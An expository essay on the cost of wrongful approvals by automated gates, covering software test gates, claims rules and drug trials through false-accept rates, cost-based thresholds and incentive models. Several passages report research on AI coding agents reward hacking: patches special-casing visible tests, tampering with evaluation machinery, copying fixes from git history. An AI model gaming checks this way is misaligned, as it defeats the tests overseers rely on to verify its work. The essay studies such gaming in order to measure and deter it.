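# Estimating the cost of wrongful approvals when an automated gate passes a gamed result

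## Automated gates, gamed results and the two kinds of error

An automated gate is a check that approves or rejects submissions without a person weighing each case. A software team uses one when test results determine whether a patch (a proposed change to a program) may join the main code. An insurer or a benefits office uses one when software compares the codes, dates and amounts on a claim with a list of rules and pays the claims that match. The statistical test in drug approval fits the definition less closely, since people at the regulator apply it and can look further. It still works like a gate to the extent that the regulator fixes the rule beforehand and the applicant knows what result its trials must show. In each case an operator sets the rules, and a submitter, who may be a person, a firm or an AI system, gains from approval.

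No gate measures exactly what its operator cares about. Tests run a program on only some inputs, and a claims rule checks the form but not the patient. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of the checks that score AI coding agents during training, calls every such check a proxy for human intent. A submission is *sound* if it meets the purpose the gate is meant to protect and *unsound* if it does not, whatever the verdict.

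The running example is an imaginary software company whose gate receives 10,000 patches a month. The numbers are also invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Of the 10,000 patches, 9,000 are sound and 1,000 are unsound. The gate approves 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones.

| | Gate approves | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound patch** | Correct approval: 8,550 | False reject: 450 |
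| **Unsound patch** | False accept: 50 | Correct rejection: 950 |

A *false accept*, or wrongful approval, is an unsound submission that the gate approves. A *false reject* is a sound submission that it turns away. Suppose that a false accept costs the company $20,000 on average, counting the outage, the repair and whatever else follows, and that a false reject costs $200, roughly a developer's time to find out why a good patch failed and send it again. The 50 false accepts then cost $1,000,000 a month and the 450 false rejects cost $90,000. False rejects are nine times as common, yet false accepts make up about 92% of the bill. (The ratio between the two losses, here 100 to 1, also governs how strict the gate ought to be.)

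### The rate and the share

The gate's *false-accept rate* is the fraction of unsound submissions that it approves: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The *wrongful share* is the fraction of approvals that are unsound: 50 out of 8,600, or about 0.6%. With S sound and U unsound submissions, a false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate r,

false accepts = aU

wrongful share = aU / (aU + (1 − r)S)

The second formula contains S and U, so the wrongful share depends on the mix of patches submitted as well as on the gate. With the same gate, the wrongful share rises to 5% if half of the 10,000 patches are unsound, and to 32% (450 of 1,400 approvals) if 9,000 are, while the false-accept rate stays at 5%. An operator who mistook the 0.6% wrongful share for the false-accept rate and applied it to the 1,000 unsound patches would expect about six false accepts and a cost of about $120,000, when the actual cost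 is $1,000,000.

The false-accept rate and the wrongful share are easy to confuse in published figures because the terms vary, so anyone reusing a percentage has to check its denominator first. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calculates its "false-positive rate" among the truly incorrect answers, so it is a false-accept rate. METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, uses the same term for a rate calculated among the patches that passed, so that figure belongs with the wrongful share. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call the wrongful share of a benchmark's passes its "integrity gap".

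### What counts as sound

Using the table requires knowing which patches are sound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. After an adjustment for noise in the reviews, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Their objections included bugs and style. The adjustment was large because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, so maintainers' reviews are an inconsistent measure of soundness too.

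Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a narrower standard. He took 873 test-passing patches from the training data of an open coding agent, ran each alongside the reference fix, and had a language model review every patch that gave a different answer on a case the issue describes. This review classed 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. Further model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labeled any of the cases. The difference in standards surely explains some of the gap between Rajan's 7% and METR's half, because an untidy patch that works fails METR's standard and passes Rajan's. It does not explain the whole gap, because the patches and the models behind them also differ. Either standard can serve in a cost estimate, provided that the count and the loss use the same one. An operator who counts untidy patches as unsound cannot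 then assign a $20,000 loss to each of them.

The measured rate of false rejects depends just as much on which tasks are checked. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, one cause of false rejects is that developers write tests to validate one specific change, and such tests can be too strict for a different but equally good solution. METR found valid patches wrongly rejected on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, while an OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in the same benchmark reject correct solutions. Both findings can be true, because a task looks hard when its tests reject correct solutions. The Qwen Team likewise found far more defective tasks among those that its model never solved. A more sophisticated gate doesn't remove the error either. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent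 Coding Systems* (2026), separate AI agents accepted or rejected code, and even the agents that let through almost no hacks rejected genuine solutions.

### Gamed results

A *gamed result* is an unsound submission that a person or an optimization process has shaped to satisfy the gate's test. It becomes a false accept only if the gate approves it, and many false accepts are not gamed.

The most common of those is the honest mistake. A developer forgets that a date field can be empty, the tests never try an empty date, and the patch passes. The Qwen Team similarly distinguishes ordinary false positives, which arise passively from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the operator replacing the tests with different ones of equal difficulty. The honest mistake would get through about as often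 as before, and the gamed result would mostly fail.

Fraud on the facts is different again. If a claimant forges a receipt, the rule would have given the right answer had the receipt been genuine. If a clinic orders an unnecessary scan because the rule pays for scans, everything on the form is true and the rule still gives the wrong answer. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call the first "altered input" and the second "altered conduct". They treat both as gaming and concede that the boundary between them is blurred. Their example is a man who straps his fitness tracker to his dog, so that it records real steps he did not take.

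Both kinds are false accepts and both cost money, but they need separating because checking the facts catches the forged receipt and not the needless scan. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, expect altered input to matter little in practice, because decision makers can turn to verified or third-party data. That argument is persuasive for people applying for loans, but less so for an AI agent that can write to the files its gate runs. The Qwen Team recorded tampering with the evaluation machinery in 8.25% of its model's attempts, although those attempts passed less often than the average one.

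People can also respond to a test by really improving. Cofone and Strandburg describe a would-be borrower who learns that lenders look at repayment history and starts to pay her debts on time. This makes her a better risk, so the lender who approves her has made no error. They also describe a deserving person who adjusts the behavior being measured because the test would otherwise give the wrong result for her. Similarly, the imaginary company saves $200 when a developer with a sound patch renames a function to pass an over-strict test.

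Whether a test prompts gaming or improvement is a causal question. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) discusses whether rewarding employees for punctuality makes them more productive. If punctuality is only correlated with productivity, the employer will get more punctual staff but not more productive ones. The paper proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem, so a strong correlation in old data is not enough. Submitters can also game and improve at the same time. In the model of *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), an applicant's true qualification depends on the mixture of improvement and gaming, but the classifier receives only the reported features.

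### Three hard cases

Bambauer and Zarsky call it gaming when a student takes a crash course before a college entrance exam, because they think such courses cannot meaningfully change anyone's readiness for college. They define gaming by conduct, but the definition above depends on the submission, so the answer varies by student. If the student was ready for college and merely unused to the format, her pass is a correct approval, and the course may have prevented a false reject. If she was not ready and learned only how to guess well, her pass is a gamed result. If the course taught her enough algebra to make her ready, she improved. This makes it harder to set a policy on coaching, but the college's loss comes from admitting unready students, not from the coaching.

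A patch that special-cases the visible tests seems easier to classify. One of the wrong fixes in Rajan's sample made an exception for the exact path that the test checks, and another recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Both are gamed results under any definition. Classification is harder when an attempt to cheat produces good code. Rajan also asked a model for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and in one version of the experiment he did not show it the reference fix. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 matched the reference fix apart from trivial formatting. The model was told to game the tests, but these patches were sound and would have cost an operator nothing.

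Whether an approval is wrong can also depend on the gate's purpose. Luo and colleagues found agents recovering the reference solution from a project's git history, the record of its past changes. A company that only wants a working fix can merge such a patch, but approving it is a false accept for a benchmark operator who wants to know whether the agent can write the fix itself.

The last case is a model that training has pushed into a shortcut. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe an example from earlier work by Helff and colleagues, in which the task was to infer a general rule from labeled examples. Models trained on an automated verifier's approval often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels. Whether the models intended anything matters under Bambauer and Zarsky's definition,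 which requires at least a knowing attempt to change the measurement. Moya and colleagues call any incorrect response that the verifier accepts a "hack", regardless of intent, so their term also covers honest mistakes. Luo and colleagues take a middle position. They reserve the word "violation" for passes that show a mechanism, an intent and an effect on the grade, and call the remaining bad passes "unearned".

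For estimating costs, the phrase "a process of optimization" is enough to work with, because training rewarded whatever passed and the outputs moved toward the test whether or not there was intent. Intent is also hard to establish. When two of Luo's co-authors labeled 39 passes by hand, they agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, but in only 31 once they also had to separate hacking from other unearned passes.

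### From a count to a cost

The cost of wrongful approvals is their number times the loss from each. In the example, that is 50 × $20,000, or $1,000,000 a month. This calculation describes last month's cost well, but it can be badly wrong as a forecast.

The number of false accepts depends on how submitters respond to the gate. If all 50 are honest mistakes, next month will probably bring about 50 more. If some are gamed results, submitters who have learned what passes will send more of it, and a change in the rules will alter who submits and how often they try again. The rate can also rise as submitters become more capable. Rajan had two models attack the same tests for 49 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Newer models do not always have higher rates, however.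 On one coding benchmark, Luo and colleagues found confirmed violations on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for its Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. They did not hold the test conditions equal across models, so these figures are descriptive, but they suggest that a rate measured once may not stay accurate.

The losses are skewed. Fifty false accepts a month could average $20,000 each if 49 cost $2,000 and one cost $902,000. An operator who traces ten of the 50 at random has an 80% chance of missing the large one, and would then estimate the monthly loss at $100,000 when it is actually $1 million.

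Finally, the errors come in clusters. Luo and colleagues found that violations concentrate on a few recurring weak points, above all git history. A weak point that has been exploited once tends to be exploitable again, including by other submitters. If the company's false accepts were independent, most months would have between 36 and 64. If they all come from one reusable trick that surfaces in one month out of ten and lets 500 patches through, the long-run average is still 50 a month, but nine months cost nothing and the tenth costs $10,000,000.

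## The approval threshold when submitters do not react

In the simplest version of the problem, submitters send the same patches whatever the gate does, every false accept costs the same amount, and the operator only has to decide how sure to be before approving.

Let p be the probability that a patch is sound, L the cost of a false accept and B the cost of a false reject. Approving the patch has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, because approval does harm only if the patch is unsound. Rejecting it has an expected cost of pB. Approval is cheaper when

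(1 − p)L < pB, which rearranges to p > L / (L + B).

With the company's figures of $20,000 and $200, the threshold is 20,000/20,200, or about 99.0%. The gate should therefore reject a patch that is 98% likely to be sound, since approving it costs $400 on average and rejecting it costs $196.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters.

| L/B | Approve if p is above | Unsound patches tolerated at the threshold |
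|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |

The threshold applies to each group of patches that the operator can tell apart, because a group can fall below it even when the average over all approvals does not. The company's 8,600 approvals are 99.4% sound on average, which is above the threshold. Suppose that 8,000 of them passed every test on the first run and contain 10 unsound patches, while 600 passed only after an automatic rerun and contain the other 40. The rerun patches are 93.3% sound, which is below the threshold. Rejecting them would add $112,000 in costs from 560 false rejects and prevent $800,000 in costs from 40 false accepts, so the company would save $688,000 a month.

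If a false reject costs $2,000 instead of $200, perhaps because many of the patches are urgent security fixes, the threshold drops to 90.9%. Rejecting the same 600 patches would then lose the company $320,000 a month.

### Elkan's version and a bookkeeping trap

The usual reference for this rule in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, still cites it in an example of choosing a cut-off to minimize business costs. Elkan pointed out that the best decision can go against the more likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

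His formula is slightly more general than the one above because it also counts the costs of correct decisions. In it, L is the cost of approving an unsound submission minus the cost of rejecting it, and B is the cost of rejecting a sound submission minus the cost of approving it. If a correct decision is worse than the mistake it avoids, no threshold is needed and the operator should approve everything or reject everything.

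Elkan also warned operators to measure all costs from the same baseline. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost table that assigned 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. He objected that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal must be equal. If the bank has one case of each of the four outcomes, it earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends 4 down. Four good loans would leave it 4 up. The bank's cash differs by 8 between the two scenarios, but the table's total costs, 6 and 0, differ by only 6.

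This mistake happens not to change the threshold, which is 5/6 with either table, but it makes the totals wrong. Counting the value of a good patch twice, as a gain from approving it and again as a loss from rejecting it, is more damaging because it doubles B. At the imaginary company, that would lower the threshold from 99.0% to 98.0%.

### Pricing a wrongful drug approval

Drug regulators have long used a fixed false-accept rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate. By convention, a one-sided test has a 2.5% chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls the conventional error rates arbitrary because they don't account for the relative costs of the two errors or what the sponsor already believes about the drug.

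*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is the fullest attempt to replace the convention with a threshold based on the losses from each kind of error. It uses Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a prior probability to each possible truth and a loss to each error, measured here in health rather than money, and then looks for the trial design with the lowest expected loss. Montazerhodjat and Lo set out the details in a 2015 working paper with the same title.

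They priced a false reject by the severity of the disease, since patients who miss out on an effective drug go on suffering from it:

severity = (D + YLD) / (D + N)

Here D is the number of deaths from the disease, N is the number of people who have it, and YLD is the years they live with disability, with each year weighted from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The inputs are age-adjusted US rates for 2010. Severity per patient is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. To estimate the harm of a false accept, Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment, got 0.07, and used that figure for every disease. They gave each drug a 50% prior chance of working. They also counted the harm of the trial itself, because some participants take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one.

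With these values, the approval threshold L/(L + B) is 0.07/0.78, or 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07/0.12, or 58%, for prostate cancer. A pancreatic cancer drug would be worth approving even if the odds were ten to one against it working.

Isakov and colleagues put the optimal false-accept rate for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, their range is 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the convention. These ranges come from the journal version. The working paper had single figures, 27.9% and 1.2%, which are also above and below 2.5% respectively. It covered 25 diseases, and the optimal rate was above 2.5% for 20 of them, including cirrhosis (16.6%), lung cancer (14.6%) and HIV/AIDS (2.8%). For diabetes, the rate was 1.3%.

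At a false-accept rate of 27.9%, about 22% of approvals would be wrongful, since the pancreatic trial in the working paper approves 98.8% of effective drugs and half of all candidates work. The case for tolerating such a high share is that a stricter threshold would reject many more effective drugs. If the trial kept the same number of patients and returned to a 2.5% false-accept rate, it would approve only about 81% of effective drugs, and the expected loss from wrong decisions would be nearly five times as high.

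The weak point is how Montazerhodjat and Lo measure the harm of a false reject. They use the full severity of the disease, which in effect assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden, although the drug in their model improves the trial's outcome measure by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If such a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, B would fall to 0.071 and the threshold would rise from 9% to about 50%. The ranking of diseases is more believable than the exact error rates.

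The method can also start from a trial design and work out how harmful each kind of error would have to be for that design to be optimal. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that a conventional trial, with a 2.5% false-accept rate and 90% of effective drugs approved, would be optimal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of about 0.02, which is lower than the severity of any disease on their list.

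### Heart-failure devices

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) uses patients' preferences to weigh false accepts against false rejects. In a survey, people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits, and their choices showed how much extra risk they would accept for another year of life. In the baseline case, the device adds half a percentage point to the risk of death within 30 days and ten points to the risk of complications. If it works, it also adds a year of life with marked limits on physical activity. For these patients, a false accept was 3.52 times as bad as a false reject, so the threshold is about 78%.

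The optimal false-accept rate for the device trial was 3.2%, slightly looser than the convention. The prostate cancer trial had a stricter optimal rate of 1.2%, even though its threshold was lower, at 58%, because the trials differ in size. The prostate trial has about 2,400 patients in each arm and separates good drugs from bad ones so well that a strict rate rejects few good drugs. The device trial has 600 in each arm, and every cut in false accepts means rejecting more devices that work. An operator therefore needs to know how well the gate discriminates, as well as the loss ratio, to choose the right error rate.

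In the baseline case, going back to 2.5% would raise the expected loss by only 1% to 3%, given the trial's stated power. The assumptions about risk matter much more. If complications rise by 5 points instead of 10, the optimal rate is 7.7%, and if they rise by 12.5 points it is 1.3%. At 15 points the table gives no rate. The optimal rate varies just as widely between patient groups. For the more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a cardiac device, it is 9.4%. For the risk-averse group even a working device was worse than none, so the best decision in the analysis is to reject it without a trial. This is Elkan's case of an operator who needs no threshold. Several device makers and the US Food and Drug Administration helped to fund the study, and manufacturers stand to gain from looser rates. However, the baseline result would loosen the gate very little, and some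 of the other results would make it stricter.

Chaudhuri and colleagues list further applications to weight-loss devices, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and wearable dialysis devices. Lo and others had also applied the method to ten cancer trials. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) quotes Lo as saying "one size does not fit all".

Regulators have begun to allow this kind of argument. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) report in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance no longer requires control of the false-accept rate when a trial uses informative prior evidence. Sponsors of these trials may propose other criteria for success, including ones based on benefit and risk. The FDA has not adopted the error rates above.

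### When the premises fail

The rule rests on four premises, and the first is that the probabilities are calibrated. About 99% of the patches that the gate scores at 99% should be sound. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example of what happens otherwise. In it, missing a sick patient is twice as costly as a false alarm, so a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above one-third. One group has a true chance of 40%, but an overconfident model, which triples the log-odds, puts that group at 22.9%. This is below the cut-off, and the entire saving from the cost-based rule disappears.

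The same distortion would hurt the patch company in the opposite way. The odds that one of its rerun patches is sound are 14 to 1. Tripling the log-odds would raise them to 2,744 to 1, a probability of 99.96%, so the gate would approve all 600.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that scores need to be calibrated only at the cut-off, because above and below it the operator needs only the order of the cases. Elkan similarly suggested finding the cut-off by experiment for naive Bayesian classifiers, simple models that tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. This is harder at 99% than at 50%, because unsound patches are so rare there. If each patch has only a 98% chance of being sound, a batch of 100 still has a 13% chance of containing no unsound patches.

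A calibrated score can also become inaccurate when the share of sound submissions changes. Suppose a patch scores 99% when nine in ten submissions are sound, and that share then falls to half. The evidence in the patch hasn't changed, but its probability of being sound falls to about 92%, and the company should now reject it. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction. In odds form, the operator divides the patch's old odds by the population's old odds and multiplies by the population's new odds, which here gives 99 ÷ 9 × 1 = 11, or odds of 11 to 1.

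The second premise is that the operator knows the losses. Uncertainty about L is harmless in itself, because expected cost depends only on the average loss, but a biased average is expensive. If the company believed that a false accept cost $2,000, it would set the threshold at 90.9%, approve the rerun patches and forgo the $688,000 saving. (Skewed losses make this mistake easy.)

Losses can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole payment if it approves a fraud and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate purchase. It gains $20 by refusing a fraud and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate customer. The bank should therefore approve a $20 payment only if it is at least 66% likely to be legitimate, and a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be. A software company could likewise require more certainty about a change to its payment code than about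 a corrected typo, as long as it can estimate the loss before it decides. In a newsletter reply, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan pointed to work with Zadrozny on estimating the loss and the probability separately for each case.

The third premise is that losses add up, so that 50 false accepts cost 50 times as much as one. But two bad patches can cost less than twice as much as one if they break the same feature, or far more if one takes down the main system and the other its backup. Losses that arrive together make the threshold wrong only when the operator cannot absorb a bad month. A company with $5 million in the bank can cover losses of $1 million every month from its revenue and still go bankrupt in a month when it loses $10 million. Such an operator should use a stricter threshold than L/(L + B), or limit how many similar patches it approves at once.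 In drug approval, Montazerhodjat and Lo multiply the loss per patient by the number of patients, so in their calculation a small benefit to many people can outweigh a catastrophe for a few. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite an extension of the method that accounts for aversion to risk and to uncertainty.

Even with all three in place, the rule can only approve or reject. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes traditional cost-sensitive methods for this limitation, because an uncertain case may be worth passing to a person.

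The fourth premise is that submitters do not respond to the rule, and gaming violates it. Elkan's correction for a changed mix of sound and unsound submissions works only if each kind still looks as it did before, and gaming changes how the unsound ones look. A looser rule can also attract worse submissions. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a pivotal trial at $200 million and the average profit from an ineffective drug at no more than $800 million. On those figures, testing a drug known to be useless breaks even at a false-accept rate of 25%, which is within the range that Isakov and colleagues recommend for pancreatic cancer. When the submitter supplies the prior evidence, as the FDA's draft guidance allows, it also has a reason to choose flattering evidence. Gelman and colleagues raise this concern and ask that sponsors state the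 prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result.

The patch company could lose its saving in the same way. Once developers learn that the gate rejects patches that needed a rerun, they can withdraw a failing patch and resubmit it as new until it passes on its first run. The 600 rerun patches then join the other 8,000, and the company can no longer tell them apart. Of the combined group, 99.4% are sound, so the gate approves them all, and false accepts cost $1,000,000 a month again.

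## How gaming changes who submits and how often they pass

The patch company's 50 false accepts come from 1,000 unsound patches, each with a 5% chance of passing. The threshold rule L/(L + B) works only while the number of unsound patches and their chance of passing stay fixed. Submitters can raise the number by sending in unsound work they would otherwise have kept back, and they can raise the chance of passing by trying again after a rejection.

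### When it pays to submit something unsound

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in which a drug company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing the trial, and an effective drug has an 80% chance. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial that costs $10 million. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run it, and every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, an average profit of $40 million, so it runs the trial. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, then on average 20 × 0.05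 = 1 ineffective drug passes for every 0.8 effective drugs that do. This makes 56% of approvals wrongful, even though the test is as accurate as before.

The general condition is short. Let a be the false-accept rate, R the submitter's gain from approval and C the cost of submitting. Someone with an unsound submission can expect to make aR − C, and has no reason to submit if

aR ≤ C, or equivalently a ≤ C/R.

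Aleksey Tetenov introduced this model of testing in a 2016 working paper, *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*. In the $1 billion case, C/R is 1%, so a 5% test attracts ineffective drugs and a 0.5% test keeps them out.

The condition does not include the operator's losses, L and B, so an operator could estimate both perfectly and still choose a threshold that attracts many bad submissions.

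Suppose that the patch company's outside contributors receive $100 for each merged patch and that an AI coding agent can produce a throwaway patch for $2. At a 5% false-accept rate, a throwaway patch earns $5 on average, so contributors have an incentive to submit more than the original 1,000 unsound patches. If another 4,000 arrive, the company has 250 false accepts a month, which cost it $5 million. It could remove the incentive by cutting the false-accept rate to 2% or by charging $3 per submission.

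Bates and colleagues applied the condition to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives the average profit from testing a drug that the company knows is a placebo.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
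| One trial with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, one success enough | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The usual two-trial rule deters companies from seeking approval for placebos, except among the most profitable drugs. The FDA does not typically use the loosest rule, although it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The figures leave out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug, which all make a placebo less profitable.

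Estimates of the break-even rate C/R differ widely. The rate is 5% for a $50 million trial and a $1 billion drug. Tetenov put it at 15% for an average drug, and the trial costs and profits in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* imply 25%. Bates and colleagues deliberately chose a low trial cost, because a company that knew its drug was useless would run the cheapest trial it could. That is the right cost to use for deterrence, and it makes the loose error rates that Isakov and colleagues recommend for severe diseases even easier to exploit.

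### Matching the reward to the evidence

A single false-accept rate can't suit every submitter. In the opening example, the break-even rate is 10% for the $100 million drug and 1% for the $1 billion drug, and the regulator may not know which one it is reviewing.

Bates and colleagues propose that the strength of the evidence should limit how much the company may earn. They measure that strength with an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is ineffective. The company may earn up to C times the e-value, where C is the cost of the trial. If the drug is ineffective, permitted earnings therefore average no more than the cost of the trial, however large the drug's market.

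An ordinary pass-or-fail test is a special case. Let the score be 20 if the drug passes a 5% test and 0 if it fails. An ineffective drug's average score is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and a company that paid $10 million may earn up to $200 million. A company with a $1 billion market would want a stricter test with a higher earnings cap, such as a 1% test with a score of 100. Bates and colleagues prove that a company with an effective drug, if free to choose among such scores, maximizes its expected earnings by choosing a test with a false-accept rate of C/R, so the regulator gets the right threshold without having to know R.

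They also prove that deterrence is the only safe policy for an operator who has no idea how many candidates are unsound. If unsound submissions are profitable and nearly every candidate is unsound, false accepts will do more harm than correct approvals do good. Deterrence makes unsound submissions unprofitable, so the worst outcome is that nobody submits anything.

The FDA does not cap what companies earn from a drug, so it could not adopt this scheme as it stands. The patch company could, because it sets its own payments. If a patch costs $2 to produce, the company could pay $40 for one that passes the present tests and $100 for one that passes a harder set with a 2% false-accept rate. Either way, a throwaway patch would earn $2 on average, only enough to cover its production cost.

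### Trying again

A submitter who fails can often come back. If each attempt has an independent chance a of passing, the chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If an unsound patch has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt (a = 5%), its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (n = 10) is 40.1%. If contributors send each of the 1,000 unsound patches up to ten times, stopping when it passes, the company has about 401 false accepts instead of 50. They cost about $8 million a month instead of $1 million.

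The usual measurement, the false-accept rate per submission, would not show this. The 1,000 patches now generate about 8,025 submissions, of which 401 pass, so the rate is still 5%. The operator has to link the attempts on each patch to see that 40% of the patches eventually pass. Keeping the number that pass at 50 would require a false-accept rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and a gate that strict would probably reject many more sound patches.

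The assumption to check is that attempts are independent. If the tests give the same verdict every time and nobody changes the patch, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the company still has 50 false accepts. Attempts become more independent when test results vary from run to run or when the submitter rewrites the patch between attempts. In practice, attempts may be only partly independent. If half of the unsound patches can never pass and the other half have a 10% chance each time, ten attempts produce 326 false accepts. Submitters may also learn from their rejections. If each failure adds five percentage points to the next attempt's chance, the total is 967.

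Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection*, studied people who can retake a test as often as they like, pay for each attempt and show only the results they choose. They proved that the best strategy is either never to start or to continue until accepted. Money already spent can't be recovered and bad results can be hidden, so anyone who had reason to start has at least as much reason to continue.

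A contributor decides whether to start based on the average number of attempts needed. An unsound patch with a 5% chance of passing needs 20 attempts on average, which cost $40 at $2 each. The payment is $100, so the contributor keeps trying until the patch passes. Without a limit on attempts, all 1,000 unsound patches eventually pass and cost the company $20 million. If each attempt costs $6, the 20 attempts cost $120 and nobody submits an unsound patch. A sound patch needs only 1.05 attempts on average, or about $6.32, so its author still submits it.

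With retries, the break-even price of an attempt is still $5, as in the deterrence condition. But a price below that is far more costly than it would be without retries, because every unsound patch gets through instead of one in 20.

Zhang and colleagues show that an operator who sets the fee can separate good submitters from bad ones perfectly, even if their test results differ only slightly. Under the most efficient policy, nobody needs more than two tests. But the result relies on every submitter placing the same value on acceptance. A contributor who values a merged patch at $130 would still send unsound patches at $6 an attempt, since a 5% chance of $130 is worth $6.50. Perfect separation is also not always possible when the operator can't set the cost of an attempt and the test has a limited set of possible scores.

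A company can also retry within a single experiment by checking the data as they arrive and stopping when the results look good. Each check gives an ineffective drug another chance to pass. If this raised an ineffective drug's chance of passing from 0.5% to 2%, the $1 billion drug in the opening example would again be worth testing.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the e-value scheme to cover this. They require that an ineffective product earn no more on average than its entry cost, whatever stopping rule the submitter uses. They prove that, if the whole reward comes at the end, this requirement is met if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an *e-process*, a running score that is a valid e-value whenever the submitter stops.

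The scheme also allows payment in stages. The chance that an ineffective product's score ever reaches a level s is at most 1/s, so a payment of r at that level gives it at most r/s on average. The operator can promise several payments as long as these r/s limits add up to no more than the entry cost. For a $10 million entry cost, a regulator could allow $100 million of sales when the score reaches 20 and a further $1 billion when it reaches 200, because each promise adds $5 million to the total.

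Bates and colleagues had already described a version with several rounds, but the number of rounds had to be known in advance. Chugg and colleagues drop that requirement, though in their model the submitter pays only once, at the start. The protection disappears if a submitter can restart the score without paying, as the patch company's developers do when they withdraw a failing patch and resubmit it as new.

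### Sound products that drop out

Stricter tests and higher fees discourage good submitters as well. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and an effective drug would earn $150 million. With an 80% chance of passing, the trial brings in $120 million on average and is worth running. If a stricter test cuts that chance to 60%, the trial brings in only $90 million and the company won't run it. A drug that would earn $1 billion is worth testing in either case. Enrolling more patients would improve the less profitable drug's chance of passing, but it would also make the trial more expensive.

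*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) analyzes this effect together with false accepts. In its model, a company knows how effective its product is, then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to enroll. The regulator sets a p-value threshold, which is the chance that a product no better than existing ones will pass. Hossain and colleagues count an effective product as a loss even if its maker never submits it. Unsubmitted products don't appear in the gate's records, so an operator who counts only false rejects will underestimate the losses from a strict gate.

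The two errors behave differently above and below a critical threshold, the point at which a company whose product exactly matches existing ones would break even.

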